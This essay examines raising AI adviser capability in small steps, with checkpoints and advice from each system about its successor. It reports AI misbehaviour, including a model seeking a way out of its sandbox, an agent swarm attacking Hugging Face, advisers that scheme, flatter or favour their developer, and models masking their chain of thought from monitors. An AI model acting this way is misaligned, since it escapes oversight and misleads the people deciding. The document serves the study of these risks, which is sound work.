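# Raising the capability of AI advisers in steps: staged deployment, checkpoints and trust in intermediate systems

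## AI advisers, capability tiers and the proposal to move up in steps

Raising the capability of AI advisers in steps is a proposal for getting advice from very capable AI without taking the whole risk at once. The developer builds a series of AI systems, each somewhat stronger than the last, tests each one before going further, and asks the current system for advice about the next. Supporters and critics disagree over how far people can trust one generation of AI to judge the following one, and over the capability level at which people should stop or hand decisions to AI.

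The running example is an imagined AI company whose staff and directors consult its AI system every day. Its engineers report that they could train a stronger one. The board must decide whether to train it and, later, whether to release it. Before voting, the directors put the question to the current system, which replies at length with a recommendation and reasons.

Real boards have begun to do something like this, though for ordinary business. IHC (2024), an investment company in Abu Dhabi, added a system named Aiden Insight to its board meetings as a non-voting observer to analyse data, assess risks and support planning. Kazakhstan's state fund, Samruk-Kazyna, went further. Its *First in the Region* (2025) presents a system called SKAI as an independent board member with voting rights, and a notice from the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of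 the Board of Directors*, records the first meeting in which SKAI took part. Both organisations were announcing their own projects, and neither announcement reports how often directors go against the system.

### What makes a system an adviser

An *AI adviser* is an AI system whose output is a recommendation, forecast or assessment that people then act on or reject. An *agent* acts by itself, for example by running programs, sending messages or spending money, and people see the result afterwards, if at all. Aiden Insight is an adviser, but SKAI is only partly an adviser once it votes.

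*Ask Your Advisor* (2026) describes an unusually clean version of the adviser's role, in which the party taking advice is also an AI. One model, the executor, works through a task and may consult a stronger model at certain points. The stronger model reads the task and the full record of the work so far, then returns written guidance with recommended next steps. It cannot use tools, act on the environment or submit the final answer, and the executor may follow, adapt or ignore the guidance. Although the adviser has no authority, its advice can influence what the executor does next, what the executor then observes and when it might ask again.

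A system's role as an adviser or an agent is separate from its capability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and measures, follows Feng and colleagues in distinguishing autonomy, how far a system acts without its user's involvement, from capability, how well it performs on tests. A very strong system can therefore remain an adviser, and a weak one can be deployed as an agent. However, the survey also cites Morris and colleagues, who expect higher levels of autonomy as capability grows. One of the scales it reproduces includes a level at which the user is the "consultant" and the agent plans and carries out long tasks, the reverse of the board's arrangement.

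How people phrase the question also matters. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), a study of how people rely on language models for personal questions, separates requests for a judgement, decision or script from requests for information that users will turn into a judgement or decision themselves. For choosing what to do, it contrasts the model as "Decision-maker" with the model as "Strategist". These categories also fit boardroom decisions reasonably well. Directors who ask an AI adviser "Should we release the new system?" are asking it to decide. They would keep the decision for themselves if they asked "Which test results would most change the case for release, and which of those tests have we not run?"

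### When advice amounts to a decision

Advice is hard to distinguish from a decision when people follow it every time. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German agency that scores people on how likely they are to repay. When she complained, SCHUFA replied that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score is an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice also reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to give the applicant the explanation the law requires for automated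 decisions, and the lender could not give it because it generally does not know how the agency calculated the score.

The ruling interprets a data-protection rule about individuals and does not govern a board taking strategic advice, but its reasoning still applies. Directors who adopt a recommendation they could not have reached themselves will struggle to explain it to anyone else. A high rate of agreement does not prove that a board is relying too heavily on its adviser, since people also agree often when the advice is good and they have checked it. The test is whether the board would have noticed and refused a bad recommendation.

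Someone may follow an adviser they distrust. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) describes a player facing N doors, one of which hides a prize. An oracle knows which door it is, but the oracle may be hostile and the player can't judge its advice. The player should still take the advice whenever the probability that the oracle is friendly exceeds 1/N. To illustrate, suppose there are ten doors, a 20% chance that the oracle is friendly, and a hostile oracle would always name an empty door. Following the advice wins 20% of the time, guessing blind wins 10%, and choosing some other door wins about 9%. So a board taking its system's advice is only weak evidence that the board trusts the system, because the directors may have nothing better to go on.

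An adviser can also shape decisions that people make themselves. *Advice from the Oracle* (2018) observes that people lose some control whenever a machine chooses which information reaches the person deciding. A reader's comment on Daniel Kokotajlo's *Types of handoff to AIs* (2026) gives the example of a president who makes every decision himself but relies on briefings written by an AI, and who may have given up more control than he thinks. An adviser can persuade as well as advise. *Self++* (2026), a design proposal for AI in augmented and virtual reality, aims to keep the two roles apart by having the adviser show evidence, alternatives and "what if" comparisons instead of a single best answer, so that the choice stays with the user. A system skilled at argument could defeat that aim by choosing which comparisons to show.

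### Four tiers

A *tier* is one level of capability in a planned series of AI systems, each stronger than the last. Four tiers are enough for the argument.

1. The *assistant tier* answers questions, summarises documents and looks things up. The board can use such a system to digest a test report, but its opinion on whether to release a stronger system is worth little.
2. The *competent-expert tier* is level with a good professional in the field concerned. Directors can treat its view roughly as they would treat a hired consultant's.
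3. The *top-expert tier* is level with the best human experts in most fields. The company's own specialists can still follow its reasoning, with effort, and will sometimes lose the argument.
4. The *superhuman tier* is far beyond any human expert, and much of its reasoning is out of reach for the people it advises.

Systems in an *intermediate tier* are about as good as human experts at the relevant questions, but not far beyond them. The competent-expert and top-expert tiers are both intermediate, and most of the hopes for the proposal rest on them.

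The divisions resemble the "Levels of AGI", a scale published by Morris and colleagues (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most intellectual work). *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the scale, with "Expert" systems at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults, "Virtuoso" systems at or above the 99th, and "Superhuman" systems above everyone. The top level therefore includes systems that beat every human only slightly. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence* gives the lower end of that level a separate name, for AI that modestly exceeds people at almost all economically meaningful tasks. It argues that much of the critical safety work will fall in this period, while the systems are ahead of people but not utterly beyond them.

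No real system fits neatly into one tier. For this reason, Morris and colleagues rate narrow and general ability separately. Their table lists the chess computer Deep Blue as a "Virtuoso" narrow system and the ChatGPT of 2023 as only an "Emerging" general one. How far machines outperform people also varies by field. Second Thoughts points out that computers are astronomically better than people at multiplying large numbers, whereas the best chess programs, which win practically every game against a human, still choose mostly the openings that people have played for decades. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay since revised, suggests that OpenAI's model o3, now superseded, may be an expert-level general AI, but only in mathematics, programming and some hard sciences.

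This unevenness is a practical problem for the board because the system's tier in mathematics is a poor guide to its tier on the questions the board faces, such as how a stronger model will behave in untested conditions. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* lists the skills an AI would need before people could rely on it for such work. It would have to be good at messy conceptual problems, at anticipating safety issues, and at strategic choices where feedback is poor. Many of these involve *hard-to-check questions*, which have no clear criteria for a right answer and on which human judgement is systematically unreliable. A developer can score a system on thousands of mathematics problems but has no answer key for scoring its strategic advice.

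### The proposal in three parts

A *step* is the move from one tier to the next, and its size is the difference in capability between them. The proposal has three parts:

1. Small steps. The developer raises capability by limited amounts and does not leap from the assistant tier to the superhuman one.
2. A test at each step. Between tiers stands a *checkpoint*, a decision point at which the developer must produce set evidence before development or release goes on.
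3. Advice from the present tier about the next. The system in hand helps to judge whether the stronger one is likely to be safe, what to test, and whether to build it at all.

*Staged deployment* gradually widens what a finished system can affect, by giving it to more users or switching on more of its abilities. It belongs with the tests, but it differs from a step, which changes the system itself. The board could approve a large step and then release the result very cautiously, or a small step and then release it quickly.

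The third part has the most distinctive literature. Carl Shulman, a researcher interviewed by 80,000 Hours, thinks people may want AI help with the problems that more advanced AI creates, and asks whether the advisers will be good enough by the time the early decisions come up. In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber imagines whole populations and governments asking the board's question. Their advisers would counsel against a runaway acceleration of AI progress if and only if it really is dangerous. He insists that nobody may build that answer in beforehand, since the advice would then deserve no trust. Redwood Research wants the first AIs that people rely on heavily to help determine whether to build more capable ones. Joe Carlsmith uses the broader term *AI for AI safety*, also the title of his essay, for any safety strategy that makes central use of future AI labour. Advice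 to a board is one narrow instance.

One can accept any part of the proposal without the others. A director might want small steps and strict tests but refuse to consult the present system about its successor, because both come from the same company and the same training methods. Another might value the system's advice and the tests but doubt that anyone can control the size of a step, because developers learn how capable a model is only after training it. A third might favour small steps just to give the public time to adjust, without any formal checkpoints. Evidence against one part therefore does not count against the other two, although a board that drops the tests has less evidence for judging the advice.

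### Six terms

*Alignment* is the degree to which a system pursues what its developers and users intend. If the directors want a frank estimate of the danger, an aligned system gives one even when the estimate will spoil their launch.

*Scheming* is strategically pursuing a hidden goal. The board's system would be scheming if it left a worrying result out of its report because it had a hidden goal and expected the stronger model to share it.

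*Deference* is acting on an AI's judgement without being able to check it adequately. The directors defer if they release the new model on the strength of a forecast that neither they nor their staff can evaluate. Redwood Research mostly discusses an extreme form, in which AIs do virtually all the work of building successors, managing risks and choosing strategy. It also describes partial deference, in which people rely on the AI for only some tasks.

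*Handoff* is the point at which people give AIs a position of trust, decision-making authority, or both. It would happen here if the board decided that from then on the system would choose which successors to train and the directors would be told afterwards. Kokotajlo thinks people can hand over trust without handing over decisions, and vice versa. In his view, someone who stays "in the loop" but approves whatever the AI recommends has handed over the decision.

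*Outside risk* is danger from rivals, misuse or other causes that continues while a careful developer waits. For example, if the board postpones training for six months, a company with weaker safeguards may release a comparable model during that time.

*Lead time* is the time a developer can spend on safety before a less careful rival catches up. If, for example, the nearest such rival is nine months behind, the board has at most nine months for extra tests. Shulman thinks having two years of lead time rather than two months could make an enormous difference when AI is speeding up its own development.

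### Bad aims and honest error

The board is really asking its system for a *safety assessment*, an overall estimate, from all the evidence, of how likely the next system is to be safe. Suppose the assessment is favourable and wrong. The adviser may have wanted the wrong thing, or it may have been honestly mistaken. ("Wanted" is shorthand for a steady tendency to steer towards some outcome, and implies nothing about feelings.)

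*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers a programme in which each generation of AI researches how to align the next. It distinguishes sabotage by a scheming system from what it calls undetected systematic errors, where the research and the safety assessment look compelling but contain a critical flaw that neither people nor AIs notice. The developers then build a misaligned successor while believing that they have succeeded. The paper sets scheming aside and argues that such errors could make the programme fail even without it. Developers who know they have failed to find a solution are in a better position, because they can still stop.

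An AI can have bad aims without being deceitful. Kokotajlo compares choosing an AI to a charity's board choosing a chief executive. A candidate may be truthful and obedient but have a different philosophy or a greater appetite for risk, and so take the organisation in a direction the board never wanted. An AI may also flatter its users. Goldhaber worries about advisers that entrench their users' existing beliefs, and a system rewarded in training for pleasing its users could tell eager directors to go ahead without plotting anything. Goldhaber and Shulman both worry about bias in favour of the developer. Shulman imagines ChatGPT recommending a regulation that happens to suit the company that made it. An observer might find it hard to tell whether that recommendation came from a skewed aim or from skewed training text.

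The advice can be worded identically in every case, so the board cannot tell the cases apart by reading more carefully. It needs to know which failure it fears most, because the remedies differ. A second adviser built by other methods helps against honest error, provided it does not make the same mistakes as the first, and so does a record of past forecasts that people have been able to score. A good record is worth much less against scheming, because a system with a hidden objective has a strong reason to answer small questions accurately and give its one false answer when asked about its successor.

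## The argument for small steps, premise by premise

The board also needs some protection that does not depend on its adviser, and small steps offer one. If each new system is only a little stronger than the last, its faults should come to light while it is still too weak to do great damage. The argument has five premises:

1. Flaws that would be dangerous in a very capable system show up first in weaker ones.
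2. They do less harm there.
3. People notice the flaws and correct them.
4. Institutions, such as governments, courts and the businesses that use AI, adapt in the meantime.
5. There is time for all this before someone builds the very capable system.

Small steps give no protection against flaws that stay hidden or that people see and do nothing about. Slow institutions are less of a problem for the developer, which might catch its own mistakes even while governments lag. Everything on the list takes time, and the developer controls only part of the schedule.

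### From GPT-2 to iterative deployment

OpenAI released a model gradually before it had published a general argument for doing so. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs before drifting into nonsense. As Nolan (2025) recounts in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, the company withheld the full model and its source code for fear of misuse, and gave a few news outlets a demonstration version. Many academic researchers thought these fears were overblown, and some critics suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI then released a partial version, and the full model months later.

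OpenAI set out the general case in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), which described its intention to deploy successively more powerful systems and gain experience with each. It argued that a gradual transition would give people and governments time to understand the technology, adjust the economy and write regulation, and would let society work out what it wanted while the stakes were fairly low. Learning from weaker versions would also leave fewer situations in which developers have only one chance to get things right. The company pointed out that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, which makes it hard to plan without experience. It also said it would change course if the harms of deployment, such as helping malicious actors, disrupting society or speeding up an unsafe race, came to outweigh the benefits.

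Two years later, in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive suddenly. On that view, all developers can do is prepare for the moment by treating present systems with "outsized caution", as the company said it had done with GPT-2. It now saw the first artificial general intelligence as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, so that developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. OpenAI calls the resulting policy *iterative deployment*. Developers release a system, watch how people use it, improve the safeguards, and do the same with its successor. Unlike staged deployment, the policy covers a succession of systems.

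Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who was closely involved in the discussions about GPT-2, disputed this account. He wrote that nothing in the company's caution had assumed a sudden leap. He said OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons each time, which was fully consistent with its later policy, and that many security experts had thanked it. He was more worried about the burden of proof. Nolan reports that he read the post as implying that a company should keep releasing models unless somebody has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and that he called this mentality very dangerous for advanced systems.

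*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which OpenAI published in April 2026, calls the concern over GPT-2 a "misplaced worry" in retrospect, but says that it led the company to discover iterative deployment. That gives Brundage part of what he asked for, because OpenAI now treats GPT-2 as the origin of the policy instead of a contrast to it. He is also still right that a precaution may have been sensible at the time even if it later proves unnecessary, and this one delayed the full release by a few months. The episode is poor evidence for the five premises, though, because if the harm that OpenAI feared was never likely, a gradual release had nothing serious to catch.

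In his statement, Altman says that iterative deployment is not OpenAI's only safety strategy, and he expects periods in which developers, governments and international agencies must solve serious problems before work goes further. The Decoder notes that he also explicitly reserves the right to change course.

### Five chances to notice, or none

A made-up example shows how much step size could matter. It uses a scale of capability levels finer than the four tiers (how to measure a level is a separate difficulty). A flaw becomes visible at level 3 and catastrophic at level 8. The imagined company has a level-2 system, and each time it builds a system with a visible flaw, it has a 50% chance of noticing the flaw.

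With steps of one level, the company builds systems at levels 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 before it reaches level 8. It misses the flaw all five times with a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 3%, so it notices the flaw about 97% of the time. Larger steps give it fewer chances:

| Size of step (illustrative) | Systems built between level 2 and level 8 | Chance of noticing a flaw visible from level 3 | Chance of noticing a flaw hidden until level 8 |
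|---|---|---|---|
| One level | Levels 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 97% | 0% |
| Two levels | Levels 4, 6 | 75% | 0% |
| Three levels | Level 5 | 50% | 0% |
| Six levels | None | 0% | 0% |

The last column drops only the assumption that the flaw is visible before it is catastrophic. Without that assumption, the size of the steps makes no difference, because the company could move up a tenth of a level at a time and still learn nothing about the flaw. A scheming system might hide the flaw by behaving well until it was strong enough to succeed. An honest system might also show no sign of it, if the flaw depends on some ability that only a level-8 system has.

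The 97% figure is also correct only if the five chances are independent, like separate coin tosses. In practice the company would probably use similar tests at each level, so a flaw that one test misses is likely to get past the others too. Suppose, again for illustration, that the company's tests can never detect one flaw in five, and that each test has an independent 62.5% chance of catching any other flaw. A single test still catches half of all flaws, but five tests now catch only about 79%. Adding more steps with the same kind of test could never raise that above 80%, but using a different kind of test could.

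### Do flaws appear early, and are they mild?

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a case that bears on the first premise. When earlier models reached the limits of their *sandbox*, the closed environment in which a developer confines a system, they stopped and went back to the user. A new model, built to work alone for very long periods, often kept trying and sometimes looked for a way out. Watching the earlier models would have given little warning of this. They may have had the same disregard for limits but lacked the persistence to act on it, in which case they would have behaved just like models that respected the limits.

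Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, makes a similar point about much weaker systems in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He compares work on the alignment risks of 2023's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Those models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very effectively, so studying them revealed little about alignment failures. He considers current models an almost endless source of insight into what can go wrong.

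These accounts support a narrower premise than the first one on the list. A flaw can become visible once a system has the abilities it depends on, and probably not much sooner. If breaking out of a sandbox takes the persistence of a level-6 system, levels 3 to 5 give no sign of the flaw, and the company in the example has two chances to notice it. Small steps still help, but the last few before a dangerous level are more useful than the early ones.

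A flaw that does appear early may look different in a stronger system. Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, regards this as the basic difficulty of alignment in *An Alien Mind*. He explains that more capable systems work with more abstract concepts and in situations further from their training, where they may fail to apply the values they learned. His example is an attack earlier in 2026 by a swarm of OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents kept to a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that went against the spirit of what training had taught them elsewhere. OpenAI conceded in 2025 that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

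Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases systems very often and changes little each time. He doubted that OpenAI could do this, since some of its systems might differ greatly from earlier ones it had deployed. His doubt is about the company's practice, and it strengthens the case for small steps.

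The Hugging Face incident is also the best available example of the second premise. According to Amodei, nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. He believes that a more capable swarm with the same degree of misalignment could have been catastrophic, and he worries that within six to twelve months such a swarm might take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. If he is right, the same flaw did far less harm in the weaker system than it could in a stronger one, as the premise requires. The time between the minor incident and a catastrophic one could also be a year or less. The forecast is his own judgement, and he gives no calculation for it.

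Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a critique of the 2023 statement, says OpenAI's supporters might argue that global warming gets worse with every fraction of a degree, whereas AI is harmless until some specific point. If so, developers can learn from weak systems with little risk of harm. However, they can't infer from the absence of harm how close the dangerous point is, because they would also have seen no harm one step before it.

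Weak systems may also harm people who never agreed to the experiment. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, objected in Nolan's article that gradual rollouts can expose the public to harmful capabilities before anyone has fully dealt with them. He called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public". A developer can partly address this objection by limiting early use to the company or trusted users, which OpenAI says it may do for riskier models. But the Hugging Face case shows that limiting who uses a system doesn't always protect outsiders, since the agents attacked a company that had no part in their task.

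### Noticing a flaw and correcting it

The third premise makes two claims, and the evidence is better for the first. In the July 2026 case, OpenAI's tests had missed the model's behaviour, but staff saw it during limited, monitored use inside the company. They paused access, built new tests from the failures, trained the model to retain its instructions for longer and added a monitor that follows a whole course of action. When they replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged the rest to be of low severity. After several weeks of renewed use, the company reported no serious evasion. This is what supporters of small steps hope for, although OpenAI was assessing its own work and several weeks is a short trial.

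Noticing may get harder as models become more capable. Pachocki says OpenAI has mainly bet on reading a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out as it works toward an answer. The company avoids rewarding or punishing that reasoning in training, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything there. He says OpenAI can rely on this method less and less, because models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that the company does have to supervise. They are also better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any reasoning down.

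The 50% chance in the example should therefore fall as the levels rise. Suppose, again for illustration, that it is 50% at level 3 and drops by ten percentage points per level, to 10% at level 7. The company would still notice a flaw visible from level 3 about 85% of the time, mostly at the lower levels. It would notice a flaw that first appears at level 6 only 28% of the time, compared with 75% if the chance had stayed at 50%. People would then be worst at finding the flaws that appear late, unless monitoring methods improve along with the models.

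A correction made at level 4 may not survive the training that produces level 5. Pachocki describes two main ways of training a system to behave well. Developers can reward good behaviour while the system learns to achieve goals, which works in ordinary cases but is unreliable in situations that the training did not cover. They can also steer the system towards the better-behaved patterns in the text it learned from, but enough later training on very hard objectives can teach it to use respectable-sounding reasoning to justify whatever achieves the goal. The board should therefore ask for the old tests to be repeated at every checkpoint.

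People may also notice a flaw and decide to live with it. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* recalls the Boeing 737 Max, whose limitations Boeing hid under pressure to catch up with Airbus, and people died as a result. Astral Codex Ten raises the same doubt about AI companies, which promise to do everything right once they decide that AI has become a threat, but don't specify when that will be. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* observes that learning by release suits OpenAI's commercial strategy. That does not make the argument wrong, but it is a good reason to set the conditions for stopping before the results come in, because a board that decides afterwards will already have a finished product and a launch date.

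### Do institutions keep up?

Governments responded to the models of 2026 and applied what they had learned from one developer's models to another's. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. When officials concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar capabilities, OpenAI had to delay the full rollout and divide access into restricted levels. The lawmakers behind three state laws on the most advanced AI call the year's incidents a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026).

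The argument for small steps depends on institutions being able to learn from one level of capability in time to act on the next. That is doubtful at the present speed. Pachocki fears that nobody is prepared for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence, and he expects the systems of the next few years to bring jumps at least as large as the recent ones.

Gradual change can also lead people to an outcome they would not have agreed to at the start. A board might approve each new system because it differs tolerably from the last one, without anyone comparing the tenth system with the first. For example, a director might accept a 1% risk of catastrophe at each step. Over ten steps, if the risks are independent, the total risk is about 9.6%, which the same director might have refused as a single decision. Pachocki comes close to this worry when he writes that the current path leads to AI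 that drives its own improvement, and that everyone needs to make "a conscious choice" about how to proceed.

Supporters of small steps can reply that a large jump also carries risks and gives people no opportunity to object halfway. That is fair, but the opportunity helps only if somebody uses it. The board could set a limit on the total risk at the start, and at every checkpoint compare the proposed system with both the first one and the latest. Public institutions would need a similar procedure. Altman's principles say that democratic processes should settle the key decisions about AI, but do not specify how.

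### Is there time?

Small steps in quick succession can be as bad as a jump. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that the company notices a flaw at level 5 and needs six months to correct it. If it advanced one level every four months, it would be about halfway between levels 6 and 7 when the correction was ready. If it advanced one level a month, it would reach level 8 after three months with the flaw still there. The company could stop at level 5 until the correction was ready, but how long it can wait depends on its lead time and on the outside risk.

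Early release may shorten that lead time. A successful product shows rivals what is possible and attracts money to the field, and OpenAI listed accelerating an unsafe race among the possible harms of deployment. In its 2025 statement, the company recalled that the release of ChatGPT had divided specialists between those who expected gradual progress and saw a chance to learn, and those who expected a sudden break and saw a setback for safety. The race is a danger on either view, because a developer with less lead time has less opportunity to use what it learns.

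The objection applies more to releasing systems than to the size of the steps. The imagined company could train its systems one level at a time, study each in private and sell only some. Rivals would then have less to copy, which would support the fifth premise, but the public and regulators would have fewer chances to adapt, which would weaken the fourth.

Holding back also lets unreleased gains accumulate. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that when Amodei called for slower progress in September 2026, Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, replied that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. If they did so for two years and then released everything, the public would face in one jump what developers had seen in many small steps. A pause in training can have a similar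 effect if the company keeps expanding its data centres, since it could take a much bigger step when it resumed training. Companies can reduce the problem by releasing withheld capabilities in increments and letting outside evaluators see them in the meantime, but neither remedy helps if a rival releases a comparable system first.

Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need for protection against other AI. Models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and some agents may pursue objectives of their own. He wants powerful AI to secure infrastructure, guard against rogue agents in real time and invent new protective measures. A careful developer that waits at level 5 while attackers acquire level-6 systems may not make anyone safer.

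Pachocki himself warns that the need for defence must not become an excuse for recklessness, and writes that racing forward at all costs seems absurd once one grasps the stakes. He also specifies that the defending systems must be aligned, which a company cannot know if it skips its tests to get a stronger defender sooner. He sees a narrow window in which people can use the best available models to secure critical systems, so some defensive work needs no further step in capability. The argument for a step is strongest where defenders have made full use of present models and still cannot cope, and even then it supports only the step that would help them.

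### When a pause is worth most

Carl Shulman accepts that time matters but questions when a pause should happen. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, which predates the proposals of 2026, he explains why he would not have supported the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. He thinks the big question is what happens during the pause. In his view, extra time is most useful once AI is automating AI research, when political support for strong measures should also be greater because the evidence of what AI can do would be plain.

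He also worries that an early pause, especially a voluntary one, could use up the opportunity for a later one. The companies most concerned about the dangers would stop, so the least concerned would gain influence. The same could happen between countries, particularly since the 2023 letter would have restricted the training of large models but not the building of chip factories and server farms. Closer competition would then leave everyone less room for caution when it matters most.

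Shulman would most like an international deal that regulates the pace of progress around the time when AI fully automates AI research. He thinks the next best outcome is a race between large blocs in which the leader is far enough ahead to spend six or twelve months on safety, and the worst is a close race between companies. He says he might reconsider an early pause if all the great powers backed a binding agreement. For now, he would rather put political effort into alignment research and government powers to supervise developers, because these measures burden their opponents less.

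For the imagined board, this means spacing the checkpoints unevenly, moving fairly quickly through the lower levels and saving the long delays for the later ones. The advice fits the evidence that very weak systems teach little about the failures of strong ones. Its weakness is that the directors would have to recognise the critical stage when they reached it, and a flaw that stayed hidden until level 8 would not help them do so. The claim that willingness to pause runs out is also uncertain. A first pause that caused little disruption and taught something might make the next one easier to agree on, and inspectors and regulators need practice. A pause that produced nothing visible would probably reduce that willingness, as Shulman fears.

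### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the text. The signatories warn of a real risk that AI development will accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They say that industry, government and society may need "the option to buy time", and that every company and country faces competitive pressure. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately setting the pace of AI development.

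Thezvi points out that the letter does not ask anyone to slow down yet, and says he would go somewhat further. Fortune calls the wording careful and slightly vague. The restraint has an advantage, because asking for the means to pause later does not use up the willingness to pause, and it would help create what Shulman wants in place at the critical stage. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why endorsement alone changes little. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off if all held back, but each gains by continuing, whatever the others do.

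In September Amodei called for an actual slowdown. He agrees with Shulman that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Two developments had changed his mind by September. AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, roughly since that summer, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what a misaligned swarm would do. He thinks that if developers spent even one or two extra years on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Training would continue under his proposal, but companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

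He proposes three measures. First, each leading company would give independent evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they could check its practices, report incidents and examine its training methods as well as its finished models. Banks already have a similar arrangement with supervisors who work on their premises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would help, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as compliance can be verified. Anthropic committed to the first measure without waiting for others.

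Rival companies quickly agreed. The newsletter writer Alberto lists Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the supporters in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, and Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. President Trump refused the slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and shut the country out of global governance. The plan does include strict limits on AI chip exports, as Homeland Security News Wire notes, which gives the charge some support.

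Other critics doubted Anthropic's motive. The company had already urged a slowdown in June, and Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that it had reportedly filed for a stock-market listing only days earlier, at a valuation of nearly a trillion dollars. Alberto reports that readings of the September essay ranged from a marketing ploy to a proposal far too weak for the danger. A company that leads the field does stand to gain from an agreement that keeps every company in its current position. But a self-interested proposal can still be sound, and independent evaluators would check Anthropic as well as its rivals.

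The refusals matter most for the fifth premise. Companies can decide on their own to admit evaluators, who can determine how carefully a developer is proceeding but cannot give it more time. More time depends on the agreements between companies and between states, and by mid-September the American president had rejected the slowdown those agreements were supposed to bring about.

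## How large a step is, and what a large jump breaks

A company that wants to raise capability one level at a time has to know how much more capable each new system is than the last. The earlier example, with its numbered levels, assumed the company knew this. Developers have four main measures: the computing power used in training, indices that combine many benchmarks, the length of task a system can complete, and its behaviour in tests. Two systems can be close on one measure and far apart on another, so a board that asks for a small step also has to choose the measure.

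### Four yardsticks

*Training compute* is the number of calculations that a developer's machines perform to produce a model. The developer knows this figure before training begins, whereas every other measure needs a system to test, so compute is the only one on which the directors could set a firm limit in advance. But it measures only what goes into a model, and better data or methods can produce a much more capable model with the same amount. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for the company's flagship model of September 2026, credits the model to years of research on several stages of training, only part of which a limit on compute would have restrained.

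Compute also matters after training. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that raising the limit on how much compute an agent may use during a test changes its measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve and how fast the whole field appears to progress. A board could approve a model based on short tests that use little compute, then sell it to customers who let it work for days.

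*Combined indices*, such as the well-known Epoch Capabilities Index from the research organisation Epoch AI, turn results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number. An index smooths out the oddities of any single test, but a one-point gain may not represent the same improvement at the bottom of the scale as at the top. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability works like temperature, where one more degree Celsius is always the same amount hotter. A higher score is decent evidence that one model is better than another, but it can't show how much better. For example, if a test asked for scientific breakthroughs, the first few successes would transform the world and later gains would matter far less.

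How large a step looks also depends on which models are counted. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. He adds that the public models alone could be read as a steady trend with a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos. The acceleration appears when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Outsiders may therefore see one large step where the developer took several smaller ones.

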